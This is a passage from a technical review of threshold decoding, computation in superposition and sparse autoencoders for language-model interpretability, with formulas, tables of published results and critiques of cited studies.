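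The critical width grows like k ln(n/k), which follows from comparing the cost of leaving a feature out with the cost of including it. Leaving all features out costs their total squared strength, which averages about 67 per input here. If the model includes all of them and is well above the critical width, Guo and colleagues' formula for the total squared error is

2σᵥ²(k²/d) ln(n/k),

where σᵥ² is the variance of the active strengths. In this example, that is about 8.8 at width 1,000. The error falls as the model gets wider, so including every feature eventually pays.

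The formula follows from the threshold. To keep thousands of absent features from activating, the bias must be about √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations of interference below zero. This bias lowers the ReLU output of every active feature by the same amount. Longer directions can restore the average strength, but they also increase the differences between strong and weak features, so an error proportional to σᵥ² remains.

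Guo and colleagues note that single-step thresholding stops working at a width of the same order, which is true if "working" means finding a good share of the active features. For 50 active features of equal strength out of 10,000, the best threshold misses half of them at a width of about 530. Finding the exact set requires a width of about 2,500 by the earlier formula. A model can therefore have a direction for every feature and still be much too narrow for a threshold to recover every active set.

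When some features are more common than others, the common ones get directions first and the critical width is larger. A layer slightly too narrow would therefore lack directions for its rarest features, and no threshold could detect them.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved bounds on how much superposition can lower the loss. For the proof, they removed the bias and replaced the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. Cubing leaves a score of 1 unchanged but shrinks a score of 0.1 to 0.001, so it suppresses interference much as a soft threshold would.

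Suppose each feature is active with probability p. A model without superposition can store only d features, so it lowers the squared error by an amount of order pd compared with always outputting zero. Linear models do no better. A model that raises its scores to the power q can use superposition to achieve a reduction of order pd^q if there are more than d^q features and p is at most about d^(−q). One active feature then adds about 1/√d to the score of each absent one. After these scores are raised to the power q, the squared errors on d^q absent features add up to a constant.

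For the cube and d = 10, the model could store on the order of 1,000 features instead of 10, but only if at most about one was active at a time on average. For less sparse inputs, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and numerical experiments at d = 10 and 15 did not settle which bound is closer to the truth.

### Why the training loss matters

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks to test how training affects recovery. The task, known as compressed computation, is to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of n sparse inputs using fewer than n hidden neurons. The network computes W_out ReLU(W_in x), so the columns of W_in are the feature directions. The main runs used twice as many features as neurons. Each input was active with probability 0.01 and, when active, had a value between −1 and 1.

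Some networks were trained to minimise the usual squared error and others to minimise the fourth power of the error. Borobia and colleagues then calculated κ for the worst feature of each dictionary, where κ is their exact limit on the number of active features for linear rules.

| Width d | Squared error | Fourth-power error | Untrained random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 4.49 | 3.16 |
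| 100 | 1.00 | 6.02 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 8.04 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 1.07 | 10.51 | 8.91 |

With squared error, recovery is guaranteed for at most one active feature at any width, because the directions have very uneven lengths. A feature with a very short direction is easy to imitate with small amounts of other features. With fourth-power error, the guarantee rises from four active features at width 50 to ten at width 400.

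These limits are for the worst case, but networks trained on squared error often failed on random sets of active features too. Borobia and colleagues applied a threshold of 1/2 to the outputs of networks of width 50. Those trained on squared error identified a single active feature in only 49% of trials. Networks trained on fourth-power error identified three active features in nearly every trial and four in 84% of trials.

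We would expect a success rate of about half from a network that has learned only half of the features. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on squared error, and it computed 50 of the 100 features almost perfectly and ignored the rest. With every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the error spread almost evenly over all 100 features.

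A calculation with a linear readout shows why the exponent matters. Suppose a layer has d dimensions for 2d features, and one feature is active with strength 1. If the layer ignores half of the features, the squared error is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 1/2. It can instead store all the features in a tight frame and halve every score, which is the best linear readout. The active feature then comes out as 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4, and interference on the other outputs adds another 1/4. The total is again 1/2, so sharing dimensions does not reduce the average squared error.

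With fourth-power errors, ignoring half of the features still gives an average loss of 1/2. Sharing gives a loss of only (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, plus a tiny amount for interference, because the interference consists of many small errors. The loss from sharing is therefore about eight times smaller.

This may also explain why Elhage and colleagues' toy model shares dimensions among features under squared error. Its last step is a ReLU, which can remove the interference after the readout. In compressed computation the readout comes last, so the interference stays in the output.

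Training only the readout did not improve recovery. At width 100, networks with a frozen random dictionary had a limit of 4.1, close to the 4.4 for untrained networks, while training the dictionary and the readout together raised it to 6.0. The benefit of training therefore comes from better dictionary directions.

It is unclear whether this benefit persists in large networks. The trained limit was 42% above the untrained one at width 50 but only 18% above it at width 400. If both trends continued, the advantage would disappear at a width of about 3,000, but four widths are too few for a reliable extrapolation. Borobia and colleagues also gave every network the same 50,000 training steps, so the widest ones may have needed more training.

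### How a threshold stops errors from building up

Recovering features once is enough for a monitor, but a deep network has to compute with the result. Suppose a layer passes every score on as a feature strength, and the next layer uses new random directions. In the running example with 16 active features, the scores of absent features have a standard deviation of 1/8. The squares of these 16,368 scores add up to about 256, compared with 16 for the active features. Interference in the next layer therefore has a standard deviation of √(272/1,024) ≈ 0.52. One layer later, it is about 2.1, which is too large to reliably distinguish active features, whose strength is 1, from absent ones.

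A threshold prevents this if every score is on the correct side of it. The layer can send exactly 1 for each active feature and 0 for each absent one, so the next layer starts with only the interference from 16 active features. A pair of ReLU neurons can implement the threshold, because the difference between two suitably scaled ReLUs is 0 below one cutoff and 1 above a slightly higher one.

If a score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, however, thresholding turns a small error into a complete one. With 13 active features and a threshold of 1/2, each layer classifies every feature correctly on about 93% of inputs. If failures in different layers are independent, only about half of all inputs get through ten layers without an error. With 10 active features, about 97% get through all ten. A network that computes over many layers therefore needs sparser inputs than a monitor that reads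 a single layer.

### Computing with stored features

A useful layer also has to compute new features from the stored ones. The standard test case is the logical AND of two features, which is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it by adding the two features' scores and applying a threshold. Without interference, the sum is 2 if both are active, 1 if only one is, and 0 if neither is, so a threshold between 1 and 2 gives the right answer.

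Li and colleagues worked out how wide h must be for a layer of such neurons to get the ANDs of all pairs right at once. For random directions and the best common threshold, the condition for large problems is

d > 2k(√ln(n − k) + 3√ln k)².

The condition for reading the features themselves is the same, but without the factor of 3 on √ln k. The factor arises because three of the four scores that bound the threshold belong to active features. The threshold must lie above the sum of the highest absent score and the highest active score, and below the sum of the two lowest active scores.

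In the running example, the formula allows up to 8 active features for computing all ANDs and 21 for reading the features. With thresholds at the midpoints (3/2 for ANDs and 1/2 for features), these limits drop to 6 and 13.

Li and colleagues also found that errors occur in clusters. If an absent feature has an unusually high score, its ANDs with many active features can all be wrong at once. The average number of errors can then be large even though almost every input has none. For very sparse inputs and the best threshold, a width of 2k ln n makes errors unlikely, but making their average number vanish takes twice that width, 4k ln n.

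Such a layer needs a separate neuron for each pair, or about 134 million in the running example. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) showed that the ANDs can share neurons. In its construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features with weight 1 and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of its features are active. To read the AND of two features, one averages the neurons connected to both.

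Suppose there are 1,000 neurons, each connected to any given feature with probability 1/10. About 10 neurons are then connected to both feature 1 and feature 2. If only these two features are active, all 10 neurons output 1, so their average, which is the readout, is also 1. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, only about one of the 10 neurons is also connected to feature 3 and fires, so the readout is about 0.1. Each further active feature adds another 0.1, so with feature 1 and five others active, the readout is about 0.5 even though feature 2 is absent. The construction therefore works only for sparse inputs.

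Hänni and colleagues proved that for a fixed number of active features and large n, a layer can make the AND of every pair of features readable to within ε using on the order of (ln n)⁸/ε² neurons. If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer needs about √n/ε² neurons, up to logarithmic factors. These results describe growth rates and are of little use for estimating the number of neurons needed at practical sizes. For n = 16,384, the eighth power of log₂ n is about 1.5 billion, more than the number of feature pairs.

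They also proved that suitable readouts can recover all the ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights. A probe that finds the AND of two features is therefore weak evidence that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

### From one layer to deep circuits

Hänni and colleagues extended the construction to Boolean circuits, which are sequences of layers of simple logical operations such as AND. Their network alternates between computing layers and error-correcting layers. Each error-correcting layer re-encodes the features in a random code with entries −1, 0 and 1 and rounds the values back towards 0 or 1. If at most k features are active at every step, a network of width about n^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, can emulate a circuit with n features per layer. It needs twice as many layers as the circuit and may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. For fixed k, a network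 of width d can emulate circuits of width about d^(3/2). Shi and colleagues point out that the argument for this result is a proof sketch.

Borobia and colleagues trace the exponent 3/2 to a mismatch between the two kinds of layers. A computing layer leaves an error of order 1/√d in the readouts, and the Welch bound prevents a linear readout from doing much better. A correcting layer can repair errors only up to order d^(1/4)/√n, again ignoring logarithms. The errors are therefore small enough to repair only if n is at most of order d^(3/2). This limit applies to their construction, and other designs may do better.

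In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) reach a higher limit by applying a threshold after each stage, which restores exact zeros and ones, so stages can follow one another without accumulating errors. The network has to compute any given list of n′ ANDs in a given order, with both inputs and outputs in superposition. Their construction sorts the inputs by how many outputs each one affects. It sends inputs that affect few outputs through separate channels for those outputs, and uses a shared code for inputs that affect many. The network needs on the order of √n′ log n′ neurons, so the number of output features grows almost as fast as the square of the width.

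Their lower bound comes from counting. The same n′ outputs can be arranged in n′! orders, and the network's parameters must specify which one it computes. That takes log₂(n′!) bits, or roughly n′ log₂ n′. A network with a fixed number of d × d weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight has only on the order of d² bits, so d must be at least on the order of √(n′ log n′). For 16,384 outputs, specifying the order takes about 206,000 bits, which would fill a 454 × 454 matrix with one bit per entry. The bound still applies if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed fraction of the relevant test inputs, provided that fraction is below one half.

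Storage has no comparable limit, since d dimensions can hold exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. A layer can therefore store far more features than a network of the same width can compute in an arbitrary, specified way. A network smaller than the bound can still compute some individual functions. The ANDs of all pairs in a fixed order are one such function, so the much smaller network of Hänni and colleagues does not contradict the bound.

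| Result | What the network computes | Active features | Width, for large problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, one layer | All pairwise ANDs of n stored features | Fixed number | About √n, up to logarithms |
| Hänni and colleagues, many layers | Sparse circuits with n features per layer | At most k at every step | About n^(2/3)k², up to logarithms |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of n′ ANDs | At most 2 | Of order √n′ log n′ |
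| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | Any ordered list of n′ ANDs | 2 | At least of order √(n′ log n′) |

The sparsity assumptions for computing with features are much stricter than those for reading them. Adler and Shavit's construction extends to larger numbers k of active features, but with an overhead of order k·2^k·log n. For 13 active features, k·2^k alone is over 100,000, which makes the construction impractical for the running example.

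Borobia and colleagues attribute the gap between d^(3/2) and d² to the difference between approximate readouts and exact thresholds. Shi and colleagues object that this cannot be the whole explanation, because a linear readout with an error below 1/2 also becomes exact when a threshold is applied to it. The two results also concern different tasks, sparsity levels and depths, so we cannot tell from the exponents alone how much thresholding contributes.

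### What trained networks compute

None of these constructions shows that training would produce such weights. Elhage and colleagues gave an early example of a trained network that computes with shared neurons. The network had to output the absolute value of each of many sparse inputs, which would take two ReLU neurons per input without sharing. It used fewer by sharing neurons between inputs. Where a shared neuron raised an unrelated output, another neuron pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set the negative value to zero.

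Evidence for compressed computation took longer to establish. The original network appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons when trained on squared error. Shi and colleagues recount that a later study traced this advantage to a linear mixing term that the architecture had in effect added to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this term.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the source of the mixing and trained on fourth-power error instead. Their network had 50 hidden neurons for 100 features, of which two were active on average. They found that it gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons to which the feature has weights of around 0.34, while its weights to the other neurons are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The network computes the ReLU by activating a feature's codeword when the input is positive and turning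 it off when the input is negative. The output layer then reads the codewords with weights very close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights.

To test this account, they moved the activations of one feature onto the codeword neurons of another. For every pair they tested, the strongest output was then the second feature. They also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one weight inside the codewords, one outside and one scale for the output. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas a network that computes half of the features perfectly has 28 times the trained loss. Codewords designed by hand to overlap as little as possible did about as well, at 1.12 times the trained loss. Which codewords training finds therefore seems to matter little, as long as they are short and overlap little.

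This code resembles the random sparse connections of Hänni and colleagues, and reading a feature mainly from its own neurons resembles their averaging. But the network computes continuous ReLUs of single features, while their construction computes ANDs of on/off features. The network has one hidden layer and no error correction, and it systematically underestimates the target outputs, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. Nobody has shown that it satisfies the construction's guarantee for every sparse input. Some of the variation in its weights is also unexplained.

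Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute all pairwise ANDs and found that they learned dense circuits instead of sparse codewords.

The small networks above have only one hidden layer, so they cannot be used to test whether deeper networks learn to correct errors between layers. Borobia and colleagues cite a 2026 study, also by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, that perturbed activations in language models and reported evidence of error correction for specific features.

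## How well does threshold decoding work in sparse autoencoders for language models?

In the toy networks, researchers chose the features and could check every answer. In a language model they have only the activation vectors, and they usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder. This small network learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The standard version picks those directions with a threshold, so the limits on threshold decoding apply to it. Its task is also harder than the earlier decoding tasks, because it has to learn the dictionary from the same vectors it decodes.

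### How the encoder sets its threshold

Researchers call the entries of a learned dictionary latents, since nobody knows in advance whether they match the model's own features. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form of the encoder. In the notation used so far, the strength of latent i is

x̂ᵢ = σ(⟨vᵢ, h − c⟩ + bᵢ),

and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector as ĥ = Ŵx̂ + c. Here vᵢ is a probe vector, bᵢ is a bias, σ is a nonlinear function, and the columns of Ŵ are the learned directions. Subtracting the vector c centres the scores. Training adjusts all these quantities together to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, usually with a penalty for using too many latents.

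If σ is ReLU, latent i is active exactly when its score ⟨vᵢ, h − c⟩ exceeds −bᵢ, so the encoder is a threshold decoder with a learned probe and threshold for each latent.

Early autoencoders for language models used ReLU and added λ times the total strength to the squared error. Suppose a single latent has a direction of length 1 and a score of s. The strength x that minimises (s − x)² + λx is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. The penalty therefore sets a threshold of λ/2, but it also lowers every nonzero strength by λ/2, as soft thresholding does.

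JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates the threshold from the shrinkage. It returns a score unchanged if the score exceeds a learned threshold θᵢ, and zero otherwise. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. With one latent, the best choice is to keep s unchanged if it exceeds √λ and drop it otherwise, so a score of 1 that passes the threshold stays at 1. A small change in θᵢ usually leaves the count the same, so the penalty gives no useful gradient for learning the threshold. Training therefore uses a smoothed approximation of the gradient.

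TopK encoders use no sparsity penalty. They keep the k highest scores, and a ReLU then removes any that are negative. The threshold lies just below the kth-highest score and differs from input to input. This method avoids shrinkage and lets researchers choose the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. But a simple input gets as many latents as a complicated one, which causes errors when the true number of active features varies. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

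Training on squared error can put a hard threshold close to the best one. In the running example with 20 active features, suppose the encoder has the right directions and handles every other latent correctly. Passing a score of θ then lowers the squared error from 1 to (1 − θ)² if the feature is active, and raises it from 0 to θ² if the feature is absent. The two effects balance when the feature is active with probability θ/2. This happens at a score of about 0.615, close to the threshold with the fewest errors, which is about 0.63. So if these encoders do badly, a poorly placed threshold is probably not the main reason.

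### One pass instead of a full search

A sparse autoencoder encodes each input in one pass, whereas basis pursuit solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the encoder as amortised inference, meaning that the computation goes into training a fixed function, which then approximates the search result for every later input. The loss in accuracy compared with a full search is called the amortisation gap. It is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return the best sparse code for every activation vector.

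O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that the standard encoder, a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, cannot fully recover the sparse code, even in a setting where compressed sensing can. The triangle is a small example, since basis pursuit can decode features of strengths 1/2 and 1 there but a threshold cannot.

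How much this matters at realistic sizes depends on whether the guarantee covers the worst case or only typical inputs. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a million features with 100 active at once. They estimate that a nonlinear decoder needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, and point out that a typical width of 4,096 lies in between. Both estimates leave out the constants in the growth rates, and the larger one is for the worst case. For typical inputs with random directions and equal strengths, the formulas given earlier imply that basis pursuit needs about 2,000 dimensions and the best single threshold about 6,900. A width of 4,096 still lies between the two, but thresholding now needs less than twice that width, rather than about five times.

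### Learning the directions

All of this assumes that W is the right dictionary. A sample of activation vectors may not determine W, even when h determines the strengths for a known W. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite classical results showing that the sample does determine W if the data are sparse enough and contain varied enough combinations of features. These results don't guarantee that a particular training method will find the right dictionary.

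Classical dictionary learning alternates between working out the strengths for each vector with the dictionary fixed and improving the dictionary with the strengths fixed. A sparse autoencoder learns its encoder and dictionary together by gradient descent. In both methods, errors in the strengths lead to errors in the dictionary's directions, and vice versa.

Errors in the probe directions quickly reduce the number of active features a threshold decoder can handle. If a probe has a cosine of 0.9 with the true feature direction, an active feature scores 0.9 instead of 1, while the interference stays the same. In the running example, if every probe has a random error of this size and the threshold is halfway between 0 and the average active score, the limit falls from 13 active features to 10. At a cosine of 0.7, it falls to 6. At 0.25, the decoder misses the 90% success criterion even when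 only one feature is active.

There is also direct evidence that training does not produce a unique dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Paulo and Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features.

### The geometry of 40 released dictionaries

A dictionary can be well or badly arranged for linear readout, whatever its latents mean. Borobia and colleagues measured this for 40 released matrices with widths from 576 to 4,096. Twenty-four are dictionaries of sparse autoencoders. The other 16 come from the neuron layers of a language model, LFM2.5-350M, and also have more columns than rows.

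Their measure is based on the leverage ℓᵢ of each direction, after scaling every direction to length 1. Even the best unit-gain probe picks up a total squared interference of 1/ℓᵢ − 1, so features with low leverage are the hardest to read. Dividing the average over all features by the Welch floor gives the ratio

R = (d/(n(n − d))) · (Σᵢ 1/ℓᵢ − n).

R equals 1 when all the leverages are the same and grows as they become more uneven. For example, with sixteen latents per dimension, R is about 1.11 if half the latents have a leverage 30% above the average and the other half 30% below.

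| Dictionaries | Width d | Latents per dimension | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 autoencoders, Qwen models | 2,048 or 4,096 | 16 | 1.0055 to 1.2018 |
| 3 autoencoders, Pythia-160m | 768 | 5.3 to 85.3 | 1.0674 to 1.0749 |
| 10 autoencoders, SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 64 | 1.0105 to 1.1351 |
| 10 autoencoders, SmolLM2-135M with random weights | 576 | 64 | 1.0038 to 1.0065 |
| 7 random dictionaries of matching shapes | 576 to 4,096 | 4.5 to 85.3 | 1.0000 to 1.0005 |

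All 40 matrices had a higher ratio than a random dictionary of the same shape. The excess is modest on average, since 20% more squared interference harms a threshold decoder about as much as 20% more active features. But latents differ widely, and one with half the usual leverage picks up about twice the usual interference. R assumes the best possible linear probes, so a trained encoder whose probes are scaled to unit gain has average interference at least this high.

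Fitting an autoencoder might make leverage uneven regardless of the data. To test this, Borobia and colleagues compared two released suites of autoencoders trained with the same recipe, one for SmolLM2-135M and one for a copy of that model with random weights. In all ten layers, the ratio for the random copy was close to 1 and lower than for the trained model. The unevenness therefore seems to come from what the language model has learned, though the evidence is from a single pair of suites.

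The ratio varied more with the layer than with the size of the dictionary. In Qwen3-8B it was 1.20 at layer 17 and 1.02 at layer 30. In Pythia-160m, widening the dictionary from 5.3 to 85.3 latents per dimension raised it only from 1.067 to 1.073. Widening also spread out the leverages, but R depends mostly on the smallest ones.

Low leverage also limits worst-case recovery. Borobia and colleagues used the smallest leverage in each dictionary to calculate a number of active latents at which, for at least one latent, no linear rule with a threshold can be right on every possible active set. This number was between 13 and 45 for the 40 matrices, and 4 to 40 lower than for random dictionaries of the same shape. All 24 autoencoders use 50 or 64 active latents, so none of them can have a worst-case guarantee at its own setting.

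"Worst case" refers to the single worst latent and to sets of active latents that may never occur in text, so the calculation does not show how often decoding fails in use. Borobia and colleagues also overstate their result when they call a random dictionary "still safe" at levels where a released one fails, because their test can prove failure but not safety. For random dictionaries with 800 features in 400 dimensions, the test gives a limit of about 26, but their exact calculation shows failure at 9.

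Dead latents, which the encoder never activates, are a further problem. Deleting them would not change what the autoencoder does, but their directions still count in the calculation and take up part of the total leverage of d. Two autoencoders that behave identically can therefore have different ratios. Borobia and colleagues note that the widest dictionaries are the most likely to contain dead latents, and that removing them from the calculation would require activation data, which they did not use.

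### Are too many latents active?

The table compares the published settings with the typical-case limit, using the normal model from earlier sections with random directions, equal strengths and the best single threshold. The fifth column shows how many features could be active at the same width and dictionary size with a threshold decoder still getting every feature right on 90% of inputs.

| Autoencoder for | Width d | Latents n | Active latents | Typical-case limit | Expected errors per input |
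|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 | 65 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 | 35 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, smallest dictionary | 768 | 4,084 | 64 | 16 | 26 |
| Pythia-160m, largest dictionary | 768 | 65,536 | 64 | 14 | 45 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 576 | 36,864 | 64 | 11 | 52 |

Only the autoencoders for Qwen3-8B stay within the limit. Those for the other Qwen models exceed it, but thresholding would make only about one error per input. For SmolLM2, thresholding would do little better than reporting no features, which gives 64 errors.

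A feature needs about 2 ln n / d of the total squared strength to have an even chance of passing the universal threshold, which is 3.7% for SmolLM2. Even if strengths are unequal, at most 27 features can have that much at once, but the autoencoder uses 64.

Given these calculations, the theory for random dictionaries offers no reason to trust that each of the 64 latents in narrow models marks a separate feature. Many of them may be active mainly because they reduce the reconstruction error. The calculations do not prove that the latents are wrong, because the number of active latents is a training setting, not a measurement of how many features the model has active. Real features also occur in patterns that a trained encoder can exploit, and the directions are not random.

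### Encoders that take several passes

If using a single pass limits performance, an encoder that subtracts the features it has found and then searches the remainder should do better. Costa and colleagues built such an encoder, MP-SAE, from a plain version of matching pursuit and trained the dictionary through all the encoder's steps.

With 1,000 latents, MP-SAE reconstructed images of handwritten digits better than four one-pass autoencoders at every sparsity level tested. It needed only half as many parameters because it uses the dictionary directions themselves as probes. With ten active latents, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the one-pass autoencoders levelled off.

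The directions in the MP-SAE's learned dictionary overlapped more, as measured by the Babel function, than those in the one-pass dictionaries, but the latents it selected for any one image overlapped less. Its strongest latents looked like whole digits, and its most frequent ones looked like pen strokes. A one-pass encoder handles such a dictionary badly because a digit and its strokes all score highly. Costa and colleagues conclude that one-pass encoders push training towards nearly perpendicular directions, even if the underlying features overlap.

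Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this plain version of matching pursuit has its own weakness, because it does not revise the strengths it has assigned. Suppose two directions overlap by 0.5 and their features have strengths 1 and 0.8. The one-pass scores are 1.4 and 1.3. Matching pursuit assigns 1.4 to the stronger feature, subtracts its contribution, and then assigns only 0.6 to the weaker one. A method that adjusts both strengths together recovers the correct 1 and 0.8.

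Vompa's *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* proposes IHT-SAE, an encoder that can make such corrections. It starts from the output of a TopK encoder and applies iterative hard thresholding with learned step sizes. Vompa tested it on the language model Qwen3-4B and the image model CLIP, with 32 active latents and four latents per dimension. The test replaced the original activations with their reconstructions and measured how much the model's loss increased. The results are averages over three training runs.

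| Encoder | CLIP: variance explained | CLIP: added loss | Qwen3-4B: variance explained | Qwen3-4B: added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 further passes | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 further passes | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.9989 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 further passes | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| MP-SAE, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

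On CLIP, both iterative encoders cut the added loss by half or more. On the language model, IHT-SAE showed no clear gain over the one-pass encoder with 4 passes, and did worse with 8 and 16. MP-SAE cut the added loss there by almost 60%, using about as much computation as 16 passes of IHT-SAE.

Vompa attributes the difference to the distribution of strengths. The language model had a few extreme activations, and matching pursuit removes these before they can distort the scores of weaker latents. The extreme activations probably also explain why every encoder explains almost the same share of the variance on Qwen3-4B. If a few huge values make up nearly all of the variance, an autoencoder can reconstruct 99.9% of it and still lose information that the model needs.

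These tests measure reconstruction and its effect on the model. They don't check whether the encoder found the right features, which would require knowing what those features are.

### Combinations missing from the training data

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data with known features. Their experiment on unfamiliar combinations of features shows where a better encoder can and cannot help.

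Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. The task was to tell from the decoded strengths whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5. A decoder that had learned to rely on the features that occurred with feature 1 in training would fail.

The best method was FISTA with the true dictionary. FISTA is a faster version of the repeated soft thresholding described earlier. It was about 97% accurate on the unfamiliar combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the information was present in the activation vectors. The autoencoders, which included ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and matching-pursuit versions, had no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the raw vectors.

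FISTA did not do meaningfully better than the original encoders with the dictionaries the autoencoders had learned, even when it started from the encoder's output.

Using FISTA during training was more successful. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used the classical method, which alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, the average correlation between recovered and true strengths rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew to 1,000 examples. More data did not help the autoencoders in the same way. With up to 500 features, the classical method reached 92% accuracy on unfamiliar combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe.

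So the encoder may matter most while the dictionary is still forming. Once an autoencoder has learned poor directions, replacing its encoder comes too late to help. Training with a better encoder does not guarantee an improvement either, since the matching-pursuit autoencoder also showed no consistent advantage. The classical method did poorly with larger dictionaries, even ones smaller than those usually used for language models. With 5,000 features, its directions had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and with 10,000 features the correlation between recovered and true strengths fell to about 0.3.

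Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on language models, by training classifiers on the decoded strengths to label texts by topic, sentiment or language. On Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 latents, average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.8% for the classical method, 95.6% for a linear probe on the raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder. On Pythia-70M, the averages were 92.4%, 92.2% and 92.2%. The classical method beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets for Gemma, but its average was only 0.2 percentage points above the linear probe's on both models. These datasets don't test unfamiliar combinations of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations in natural text.

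### Judging latents without an answer key

The most basic objection to any claim that an autoencoder has decoded a language model's features is that the true features are unknown. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as reconstruction error or whether a verbal description of a latent predicts when it is active. Shi and colleagues point out that a latent can have a good description even if the network does not use it. Intervening on a latent can test whether the network uses it, but does not show which features are missing from the dictionary.

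Tests on synthetic data give a partial answer. If an encoder fails on data built as sparse sums of known directions, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Success on such data is less informative, because a language model's activation vectors may not have that form.

Random baselines raise a more specific doubt. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values, and that these scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations.

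The size of a typical dictionary makes this less surprising. Among 65,536 random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of the largest Pythia dictionary, some will match any vector fairly well. If we select the 64 directions with the highest scores for an arbitrary vector and fit their strengths by least squares, they account for about half of the vector's squared length. Selecting 64 directions without looking at the scores would account for only 8%.

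The baseline result shows that a high score on those evaluations is weak evidence unless a random dictionary scores much lower, though trained dictionaries may still contain something real. The comparison by Borobia and colleagues between a trained and a random language model passes a test of this kind, since the two models produced measurably different dictionaries. But uneven leverage is evidence only that the dictionary reflects something the model learned, not that each latent is a feature.

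Autoencoders can also split one feature of the network over several latents, and Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder that does this may still score well. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* addresses the same problem in image models. If a dangerous feature is split over four latents that each cover a quarter of the contexts in which it occurs, a monitor that applies a threshold to only one of them misses three quarters of the cases.

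When a feature is split across four latents, a monitor can detect it by raising an alarm when any of the four passes its threshold. Each latent is four times rarer than the feature, so the best threshold is higher by σ² ln 4, which is only about 0.03 in the running example with 20 active features. Splitting is harmless if the monitor includes the complete group, but it is hard to discover which latents belong together, and a monitor that omits one misses the contexts that latent covers.

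Finally, the activation vector may contain structure that is not a sparse sum, such as quantities that vary continuously. Treating each value as a separate feature, as Vompa does for the days of the week, is practical only when there are few distinct values.

Structure that the dictionary leaves out also makes the features it does contain harder to detect. For random directions, the score of an absent feature has a standard deviation of ‖h‖/√d, whatever h consists of. In Vompa's tests on CLIP, even the best encoder left 24% of the variance unexplained. That unexplained part disturbs the scores as much as active features with the same total squared strength would, and a decoder cannot subtract it because the dictionary has no directions for it. If it tends to point along particular latents, those latents will produce false detections whenever it is present.
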